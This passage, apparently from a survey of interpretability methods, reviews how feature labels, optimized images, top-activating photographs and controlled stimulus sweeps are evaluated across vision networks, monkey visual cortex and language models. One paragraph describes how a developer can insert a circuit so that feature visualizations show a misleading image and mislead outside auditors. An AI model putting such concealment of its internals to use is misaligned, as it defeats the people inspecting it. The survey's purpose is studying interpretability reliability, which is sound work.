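If weak activations show that a label is too narrow, the obvious improvement is to include some of them in the examples used to write it. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features. They wrote labels from top examples alone, from a random sample of all activations, or from equal numbers of examples at each level of activation. They tested every label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not.

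Labels written from a wider sample of the data are modestly better on average than labels written from top examples. In the detection test, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature, and guessing would score about 0.5. The median score was 0.72 for labels from top examples and 0.74 for labels from either kind of wider sample. Fuzzing, a version that tests individual tokens, showed a slightly larger gain, from 0.73 to 0.76 or 0.77. On a third test, which compares the label and the passages by numerical similarity, labels from top examples did best.

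Labels from top examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations, a trade-off that the averages don't show. Using a wider sample can improve a label or make it worse. For one feature, the top examples produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

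Reading more of the data improves a label only if the labeller can still find the pattern. In the food example, the narrower sample produced the better label. If that label scored 0.89 on passages from the whole range, the food pattern must have extended well below the top activations. The wider sample presumably contained the pattern too, but the labelling model missed it among the less obvious cases.

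A 2026 forum post, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, reports a much worse result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 random features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, using each feature's five strongest examples. Another Claude model then tested the labels on the 6th to 15th strongest examples. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. On a similarity test, about 40% of the labels were closer to the inactive passages than to the active ones. An alternative method based on natural language autoencoders did no better.

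Feature 62551 got a label about Redbubble, a website that sells printed products. Its top three examples were about Redbubble, but the fourth looked like a list of questions and answers from a honey shop. The seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

The author acknowledges that the tests may be at fault rather than the labels, and there is good reason to suspect this. Labels from top examples scored 0.72 for Paulo and colleagues, whose test included even the weakest activations, so it would be strange for such labels to fail completely on the 6th to 15th strongest. The small number of examples doesn't explain the failure, since Paulo and colleagues still got 0.71 when they showed the labelling model only ten. The author blames the long tail of weak activations, but the 15th example is in that tail only if the feature has few examples.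 Running the same tests on a few features with obvious labels would have helped to show whether the tests worked. The Redbubble feature is a good example of a label that fails almost immediately, but the near-chance averages are poor evidence about labels in general.

Sampling across the activation range is now common. *DECODE* (2026) uses five examples from each quarter of the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes labels from up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter, and tests them on separate articles. Some of its tests use hard negatives, which are passages where the labelled feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the labelling model some documents where the feature is inactive, then checks whether the label can predict how strongly other documents activate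 the feature. This test is more demanding because a label that fits only the strongest examples is little help in ranking the rest.

### What wider reading leaves open

Reading examples from across the activation range can correct a label that is too narrow, as it did for "buffer", and reading several corpora can show that a label holds only in one kind of text. Both improve the estimate of specificity but reveal little about sensitivity, because the reader still sees only passages that activate the feature.

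Natural data can help with that too, if the reader searches by content instead of by activation. Robert_AIZI proposed finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a corpus and plotting the feature's activation on each one. This takes little effort and would quickly show whether the feature often fails to activate on the phrase. The same check is much harder for a label such as "deception", which has no fixed phrase to search for.

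Confounding is harder to resolve by reading more data, because a second corpus can separate two properties only if they occur apart there, and some pairs, such as Hindi and Devanagari, hardly ever do. Even when the corpora differ, as they did for neuron 221, the reader may have several descriptions without knowing what connects them. Questions about songs, dated events and objects coming out of pockets might share a grammatical structure, or the neuron might respond to several unrelated things. To find out, someone would have to take one of those sentences, change one part at a time, and see when the activation falls.

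## Experiments on people predicting activations from natural and synthetic images

Researchers studying image models hoped to find which part of an input matters more quickly than by editing photographs one at a time. They would use an optimization program to generate an image containing only what activates the unit. Several experiments have since tested whether these images help people understand a unit better than its top-activating photographs do, and mostly they don't.

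### The case for optimized images

A photograph shows many things at once. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit that is active on a picture of a bird on a branch. A viewer can't tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Looking at the nine photographs that activate the unit most strongly may not help, because a unit can respond to several kinds of thing and all nine may show the same kind.

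Optimization should leave out the branch unless the branch matters. Each step changes the image x in the direction that raises the unit's activation a(x) fastest:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∇a(xₜ)

Here ε is the step size. This rule often produces a fine-grained pattern that activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognizable. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images, such as very jagged ones, and maximize a(x) − R(x). The images become easier to recognize, but their appearance now depends partly on the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues add that runs from different starting noise often end in similar images, so optimization can miss a second kind of input that activates the unit.

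### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of Inception v1, a network trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. Each unit was a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image, and they averaged its activation over all positions.

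In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine from the opposite end of its range. The references were either all photographs or all optimized images. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, they performed close to chance.

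In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 91% accuracy for photographs and 72% for optimized images. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimized image. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that earlier researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, although with so few participants a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

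One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs, which is reasonable. However, participants may also have simply matched similar-looking pictures without working out what the unit responds to. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not say how they did it.

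### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimized images could still argue that the images' real advantage is separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in Inception v1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to birds should choose the copy in which the bird is visible.

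The study recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each of five groups for the main comparison. Participants scored 67% with optimized references and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Those who saw no references still scored 60%. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden would have scored 63% without any information about the unit.

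These results rule out a large causal advantage for optimized images, though not one of a few percentage points. The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the reference images. A square of fixed size may not cover the part of the image that matters, and accuracy tended to be lower when the two patches had similar effects. Even the two researchers who designed the experiment scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

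### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Inception v1 is a small, old network, so the results might not have applied to later ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for nine models that differed in size, design and training data, which ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. They picked 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

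With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than Inception v1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs also beat optimized images in every model where the researchers compared them. (They left out the vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted way to make optimized images.)

The most important result for anyone who writes labels is that accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs were less extreme. In two of the models, the researchers kept the same extreme references but took the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, with correspondingly less extreme photographs at the weak end. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where participants with optimized references were close to chance. A photograph at that percentile is still a very strong example,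 although around 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs would activate the unit even more.

Units that were easy to predict at extreme activations were not reliably easy to predict at less extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the photographs that activate a unit most strongly might form a separate group that activates it for a different reason. They found that the distribution of activations declined smoothly, with no separate peak. This makes a separate group less likely, but several causes with overlapping contributions can also produce a smooth decline.

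### What the choice between two photographs measures

A label can lead people to the right answers on this task and still describe the unit poorly. Suppose a unit is most active on dogs' faces and moderately active on anything furry. If people must choose between a dog's face and an empty sky, the labels "dog's face", "fur" and "animal" all lead to the right answer. An image of a fur coat would help distinguish these labels, but it would never appear in the test because it activates the unit only moderately.

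Participants can even succeed without knowing what activates a unit strongly, if they see images that activate it only weakly. If those images all show corn, for example, a participant can rule out the new photograph of corn. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%.

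Colin and colleagues argue that this makes scores for different models hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, because ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve, so it is also reasonable to divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. This gives 23/40 and 26.4/46.4, or about 57% for both. The safest conclusion is that the two models don't clearly differ.

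However, elimination can't fully explain why photographs beat optimized images, because photographs also did better in the 2020 experiment when participants saw no weakly activating references.

The success of a machine version of the task is another reason to doubt that it measures understanding. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, it calculates Δ, the average similarity to the strong references minus the average similarity to the weak ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

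p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the strongly activating photograph and Δ₋ to the other one. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data.

Across units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The program also predicted which units would be unusually easy or hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions. The researchers then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that better classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

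This program only compares pictures, without forming a label, and it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow. People may do something more sophisticated, but their scores seem to depend largely on how similar a unit's extreme images look.

### Newer tasks

Colin and colleagues studied SAE features from six vision transformers, using tasks that did not involve choosing between two images. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw an optimized image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The median score ranged from 71 to 86 out of 100 depending on the model, with 50 as chance.

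In the other task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicking in the right place, so confidence is a poor guide to understanding. One measure scored the descriptions by their similarity to parts of the nine photographs that activated the feature most strongly. A label can therefore score well by fitting the top examples, and the measure can't show whether it fits weaker ones.

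For language models, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an odd-one-out task where chance is 20%. People averaged 65% across 56 SAE features. They scored 78% when the examples came from the highest activation levels and lower on weaker examples, though still well above chance. The decline is much gentler than in the 2023 image study, but the tasks are too different to show that text features are easier to understand. Sampling from the whole activation range is a clear improvement. In contrast, *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) has people match groups of 24 photographs drawn only from the 48 highest or 48 lowest activations among a million images.

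### How far optimized images can be trusted

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimized images show almost anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimized. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then produce an optimized image of a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer of Inception v1 this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't rely on optimized images if the developer has a reason to hide something. Top-activating photographs aren't a complete safeguard, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate them too.

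Most networks contain no such circuit, but the problem can arise without a dishonest developer, since even the ordinary Inception v1 processes optimized images and photographs differently.

Most of these results concern an optimization method from 2017, and newer methods produce more natural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the older method puts far too much fine detail into images for some modern networks. Their method, MACO, fixes the amount of coarse and fine detail at the average for real photographs and optimizes only how the detail is arranged. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study with 58 volunteers in which, for units in the middle of a network, 95% of answers were correct with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the older method's. These figures compare only optimization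 methods, so they don't show that any of them now beats photographs.

Some newer tests measure only whether the images have a clear theme. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of optimized images for 100 SAE features and rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The newest method got the highest ratings. But a clear theme can still be the wrong label for a feature, and in BERT even random directions had top examples with clear themes.

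### Why these results don't apply to parametric sweeps

People were 92% accurate with top-activating photographs and 82% accurate with optimized images, which supports the claim that the photographs are better for predicting which of two extreme photographs activates a unit. This result does not show that natural stimuli are better than synthetic ones in general. Both kinds of reference image show only the ends of the unit's range, and neither varies a known property systematically.

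A sweep provides different information. For example, a person could use a tuning curve from lines or curves drawn at known angles to predict how much the activation will fall if the line turns by 20°. None of these experiments tested such predictions or gave participants a sweep to learn from.

The 2021 experiment came closest because it included what was in effect a sweep over position. The researchers compared the patch's effect at every possible position in the photograph to find the most and least harmful ones. Participants saw only those two extremes and had to guess which was which, since seeing all the measurements would have given away the answer.

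## Sweeps of drawn and generated images in vision models and visual cortex

Neuron 379 in layer mixed3b of Inception v1 (3b:379) has many clocks among its top-activating photographs, and someone who looked only at those photographs could reasonably label it a clock detector. In 2020 the Circuits project, a collaboration trying to reverse-engineer Inception v1 neuron by neuron, argued that the neuron detects curves. The researchers studied ten such neurons, which took months instead of the week they expected, partly because they drew their own stimuli as well as sorting photographs.

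### Four claims about one neuron

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and the researchers separated four of them because each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neuron responds to curves, and not to something that tends to accompany them | Optimized images, and pictures of what earlier neurons contributed |
| Generality | It responds to many kinds of curve, largely regardless of radius, colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
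| Purity | It has no second, unrelated function | Photographs from all levels of activation |
| Family | The ten neurons together cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

The clocks are a problem for the causality claim. Because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, each neuron in the layer below contributes its activation times its weight. The researchers turned these contributions into a picture for each photograph, and the pictures showed curves. This evidence is useful but not fully independent of the label. The weights are arranged to pick out a curve, so the picture may look somewhat curved even when the photograph contains only noise.

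To test the purity claim, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample took a fixed number of images from each band of activation, measured before ReLU, to include strong, weak and negative responses. The researcher sorted the images into four groups: curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves (for example, too flat or interrupted by an angle), images with no curve, and curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Good curves at the preferred orientation produced the strongest responses, imperfect curves produced weaker ones, and curves at the wrong orientation produced the most negative values.

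However, the labeller put many images that activated the neuron in the "no curve" group. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether faint curves were real. The contribution pictures suggested that many of these images did contain subtle curves, and the researchers concluded that in such cases the neuron detected curves better than a person did.

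### How much of the activation the label explains

The sorted sample shows little of what the neuron usually does, because strong activations are far rarer in ordinary images than in the sample. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The strong responses to clear curves are too rare to see on a plot of how common each activation level is.

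The researchers therefore weighted each activation level a by its strength as well as its frequency p(a), a measure they called contribution to expected value. The share that belongs to curves is

Σ a · p(a) · P(curve | a) / Σ a · p(a)

where P(curve | a) is the share of hand-sorted images at level a that showed a curve. Curves and imperfect curves together came to 55%. The researchers regarded this as conservative, since later layers sometimes keep only the highest of several activations, which makes strong responses matter even more.

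They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. That may be right, since the labeller missed many subtle curves, but nobody re-sorted the images to see how much the figure would rise. Without that check, 55% makes "curve" a good label but doesn't establish purity.

Sensitivity was even harder to measure. Most of the images that the labeller called curves were ones where the neuron was weakly active or inactive, and the researchers gave no figure for recall because labelling mistakes would have dominated it. If the labeller wrongly found a curve in 2% of the inactive images, which made up 89% of the dataset, those mistakes alone would be 1.8% of the dataset and could easily outnumber the clear curves.

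### Drawing the curves

A dataset contains almost every kind of curve, but their orientations and radii are not labelled. So the researchers wrote a program that draws curves with a chosen orientation and curvature, and measured how each neuron's activation varied with both.

Some of these plain drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawn curves have no numerals or hands, so a clock isn't necessary to activate 3b:379. I find the drawings better evidence for the causality claim than the optimized images, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in a drawing. Using filled shapes or different colours made little difference, which is consistent with the generality claim.

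The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and even responded weakly to straight edges in the right orientation. This suggested that they might respond to any shape with the right orientation, with curves as only one example. To test this, the researchers drew angles, each made of two straight lines, and varied them in the same way. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps, and each rounder version produced a higher maximum response than the one before. The neurons therefore do prefer curves, but their response weakens gradually as shapes become less curved, which the top photographs would not have shown.

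The sweep also exposed two weaknesses. First, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so a label such as "curves that open downwards" is right about the average response but can be badly wrong about two nearly identical drawings. Second, the family of neurons covers orientations unevenly. When the researchers plotted activation against orientation around a circle (a radial tuning curve), they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps. Each neuron's top photographs would still have supported the label "curve", and the missing orientations become noticeable only when orientation is measured on a scale.

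In at least one case, photographs led to a better label than drawings did. In the next layer, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Its top-activating images show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is probably better described as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions. A sweep over flat curves could only reveal its responses to parts of that shape.

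A sweep over plain curves would also have missed combing, in which the optimized images for these neurons include short lines perpendicular to the curve. These lines seem to raise the activation. One proposed explanation is that real curves often have them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If so, the marks help explain why clocks rank near the top, and the full label is something like "a curve, preferably with ticks".

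### Whether the gaps are real

If no neuron responds to curves at some orientation, the network may be unable to represent them, or it may represent them with a combination of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested the second possibility by training SAEs on the same network and measuring how their features responded to the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at orientations that none of those neurons covered.

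The SAE also split one of the double-curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly into three features: one for each of the two curves and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on feature activation. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This fits the suspicion but isn't decisive, because a stronger penalty changes what every feature responds to.

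Gorton took dataset examples from ten evenly spaced intervals of activation to avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. Gorton describes the work as a very early report, and it gives examples without a systematic count. The curve SAE covered only one branch of the layer, and later experiments on the whole layer found that many features spread across branches, so it may have missed others. But the existence of the gap-filling features is hard to dispute, because the drawn curves place neurons and features on the same scale. From top photographs alone, Gorton could have labelled features "curve" but could not have told which were new.

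A more radical answer is that the network has one representation of curves, and both neurons and SAE features cut it into pieces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced the single directions of an SAE with blocks of several directions, so that a feature can have a position within its block as well as a strength. One block of 16 directions was active for curves at all orientations. As the drawn curve turned through an angle θ, the block's contribution to the network's activations traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

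m(θ) = Σ (pₖ cos kθ + qₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The vectors pₖ and qₖ give the size and direction of each wave. The wave with k = 1 repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The wave with k = 2 accounts for 18%, and a third wave adds 12%. The second wave repeats every 180°, so it has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down. Some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations, which has long been a puzzle. Such neurons could be responding mainly to the second wave, which would explain this behavior.

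Fel and colleagues conclude that the fragments come from the method of analysis, not the network. The single block makes the gaps look much less important. The waves need more caution, because enough of them can describe any closed loop, and a sweep over orientation will produce a closed loop from almost anything that responds to orientation. Fel and colleagues therefore compare the result with a random baseline, and the first three waves are well above it. A sweep restricted to curves also can't show whether the block responds to something else.

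*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the method to a newer architecture. It fills every patch of an image with a drawn curve and plots each feature's activation against the angle, keeping only the highest activation at each angle over all patches and curvatures. This makes a feature's preferred orientation easy to find, but it would hide the fragility that the earlier heat maps showed.

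### Features nobody expected

Curves are an obvious thing to draw, but for a much less obvious family of neurons in Inception v1, the photographs had to come first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), also from the Circuits project, describes 15 neurons in the layer before the curve detectors. Their top photographs often show a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's mesh or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The paper also reports activity on the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen and on the text of a watermark, which the label "object boundary" would not cover. These images all have fine detail on one side and little detail on the other.

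The researchers then drew patterns with closely spaced waves on one side and widely spaced waves on the other. They varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two spacings. The patterns activated the neurons despite containing no objects, so a change in the amount of detail is enough to activate them. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the preferences of the 15 neurons covered the full circle.

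A second sweep tested the neurons' inputs, which fall into two groups, one apparently for fine detail and one for coarse. To check that these groups don't just respond to particular textures, the researchers drew patches with a single spacing and rotated them. Both groups responded to the spacing, and rotation had little effect, which is consistent with the labels.

"Object boundary" was a reasonable guess, though. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer that draw most heavily on this family, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind. The network seems to use a change in detail as a clue to a boundary between objects. The label for what activates these neurons therefore differs from the label for how the network uses them.

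Mouse brains may contain something similar to the high-low frequency detectors, though the resemblance is only suggestive. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, describe neurons that prefer a fine texture in one part of their receptive field and a fixed, coarser pattern in the other. The fine texture can shift without much effect on the response. The researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to generate 20 images that were as different as possible while each kept at least 85% of the highest predicted response. The differences among these images show what the neuron tolerates, so the researchers didn't have to choose a property to vary.

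They then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the sets produced on average 75% of the response to the single best image, somewhat less than predicted. Natural images would have been a poor substitute, because in a search of 41 million image crops, only 0.006% had a predicted response as strong as the generated images were designed to produce. Even a very large corpus may therefore contain too few strongly activating images to show which differences between images don't affect a neuron's response.

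### Shapes made for monkeys

Another advantage of a fixed set of stimuli is that different researchers can show it to very different systems. Area V4, in the middle of the visual pathway, contains neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's outline at a particular place, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Neuroscientists had measured this selectivity in monkeys with 362 images, made from 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed the same images to AlexNet, an early image classifier, to test whether training on photographs produces the same kind of selectivity.

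They described each unit with a model that neuroscientists had already used for V4. It scores a point on the outline, with curvature c at angle a around the shape's centre, as

exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s²) · exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2t²)

Here c₀ and a₀ are the preferred curvature and angle, and s and t measure how quickly the response falls off on either side of them. Many of AlexNet's units fitted this model about as well as good V4 neurons did. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had a correlation with the model above 0.5, and none matched the best trained units. The selectivity therefore depends on training and not only on the network's design.

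A careful sweep can still produce the wrong label. Unit 113 in the second layer fitted the model well, with a correlation of 0.78 and a preference for sharp points at the upper left. The eight shapes that activated it most all had such a point. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its ranking of the shapes became almost unrelated to the original one. A detector for pointed outlines should have ranked the shapes similarly in both positions. The reason for the change was visible in the photographs that activated the unit most, which showed lines at one orientation, on surfaces as well as at the edges of objects. The pointed shapes happened to have long edges in that direction.

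In the middle layers, the photographs agreed better with the shapes. One unit preferred upward points, including wolves' ears and steeples, and another preferred the lower edge of light objects, especially dogs' paws. In the deepest layers, the shapes were informative but incomplete. For the ten units per layer that most resembled V4 neurons, in layers two to four the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape, and in the last layer it produced more than eight times the response. Those deep units probably also respond to texture, colour and context, which white shapes on a black background could not test.

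The same doubt applies to V4 neurons in monkeys. Pospisil and colleagues point out that a neuron that seems to prefer a certain curvature may also require a texture or colour that the shape set lacked.

### Descriptions of monkey neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, combined natural and generated images in one automatic procedure to study 205 monkey neurons in V4 and 438 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A million images are too many to show a monkey, so they used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on recordings to predict the neuron's response to any image.

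The procedure ranks 1.2 million photographs by the twin's response and takes the top 15. For neurons that respond to most images to some degree, it also takes the bottom 15. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro describes each photograph in detail and summarizes what each set has in common. It then writes 15 prompts from that summary, an image generator turns them into new pictures, and the twin predicts the response to each. For one V4 neuron, the summary described a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye, and the new pictures showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights.

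The bottom 15 need justification, because a weak response usually means only that the preferred thing is absent. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that many neurons in V1 and V4 are active even when the monkey sees a plain grey screen, and that particular features reduce their activity below that level. For these neurons, the image the twin ranked lowest in a test set also tended to produce a low response in the recordings, whereas for neurons that are silent most of the time, it could fall almost anywhere in the recorded order. SAE features resemble the second kind, since they are at exactly zero for nearly every input. The curve detectors resemble the first kind, but only before negative values are set to zero.

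The table gives the share of neurons whose response to the best new picture reached the top or bottom 5% of responses to photographs. The control applies the same adjustments to random photographs.

| Area and aim | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, raise the response | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, lower the response | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, raise the response | 96.1% | 8.1% |
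| V1, lower the response | 56.6% | 23.5% |

These results are impressive for descriptions that Gemini wrote in a single pass, and the gap from random photographs is too large to come from the adjustments alone. But the test is easier than it looks. The score counts only a neuron's best picture, so a description can pass even if most of the pictures made from it fail. Random photographs are also a weak control, since a much too broad description would beat them, and the description of a similar neuron might too. Pictures made from other neurons' descriptions would have been a better control, because they would test whether each description fits its own neuron better than others do.

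The descriptions often left out a feature's position, size or orientation, so the procedure rotated each picture through 360 degrees, shifted and rescaled it slightly, and kept the version with the strongest predicted response. These adjustments matter most in V1, where orientation is one of the main differences between neurons. A description such as "fine parallel stripes" could succeed for many V1 neurons once the procedure had found the right angle, so the 96.1% for V1 doesn't show that the descriptions captured each neuron's preference.

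Lad and colleagues present V1 as a check on the method, since the method rediscovered oriented edges there without anyone supplying knowledge of neuroscience. I'm less convinced, because the prompt asked about orientation and Gemini's training data presumably included a good deal about V1.

The paper reports two further limits. First, the new pictures were tested only on the twins, never on the monkeys, and the study kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded almost half of those recorded in V4. Second, the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from images like those in ImageNet, which was also the source of the photographs. Shared training data may therefore make their outputs agree on features that are common in such images, and a test with drawings or scientific images would help rule this out.

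Success at the extremes also doesn't establish how a neuron responds to the images between them. Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar about 200,000 images were to a neuron's most and least activating images, and tried to predict the response from those two similarities. For V4 neurons with graded responses, a linear fit explained an average of 23% of the variation in the twin's predictions, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. The extremes therefore carry information about the response, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, at least with this measure of similarity.

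The combined method therefore works well for finding the kind of thing a neuron responds to, especially in V4, where a person would hardly know what to draw. It is weakest on orientation, size and position, the properties that a drawn sweep measures best. The search over rotations already computes most of what such a sweep needs, because the twin predicts a response to each picture at many angles. The procedure keeps only the highest response, but plotting all of them would give a rough tuning curve to go with each description.

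## Controlled sweeps in language models

A program can vary only a few properties of a text in steps, such as a word's distance from the start of its line or the size of the numbers in a sum. Meaning can't be varied in steps, so the closest thing to a sweep is to keep the meaning fixed while changing the language, alphabet or wording.

### Counting characters in a line

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. To continue such text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens and not a picture of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the unfinished line already has 42. "Tin" would fit, but the next word is "aluminum", which needs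 ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line first.

To make their stimuli, they removed every line break from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. The same passage can therefore appear at 28 widths, with the same words at different positions in the line. In a natural corpus, line width tends to vary with the kind of document, which makes the two hard to separate.

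The features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. For each feature, the researchers averaged the activation over all tokens at the same distance from the last line break and plotted the average against that distance. Ten features had smooth tuning curves. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and features active later in the line had wider ranges. At most positions two of the ten are active, so their relative strengths indicate a token's position more precisely than either range alone. The curve detectors in Inception v1 divide up orientations in much the same way. Crosscoders of three different sizes produced very similar curves, so the division isn't specific to one training run.

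Gurnee and colleagues had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely connected with line breaks, but "their differences were not obvious from flipping through the activating examples". The differences became clear only when they tested the features on the synthetic text. This is unusually direct evidence favoring sweeps over top-activating examples in a language model, because the same people tried both methods on the same features. But the evidence is only their reported experience, since nobody gave the examples to a group of readers and counted the correct labels.

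A feature tuned to positions 35–55 characters into a line is hard to label from its top examples, because they show various words in the middle of various lines and nobody counts characters by eye. Short excerpts make it harder. A token averages about 4.5 characters, so a token 62 characters into a line comes about 14 tokens after the line break. If a labelling model receives 24 tokens centred on the activation, the excerpt usually won't include the line break.

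However, the sweep also depended on the features, because the researchers learned from them which quantities to vary. They had first tried to find the counting mechanism without features, by training simple predictors on the model's activations, and made little progress. At that point they didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the current position, or that it represents the width only at line breaks.

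### Varying two properties together

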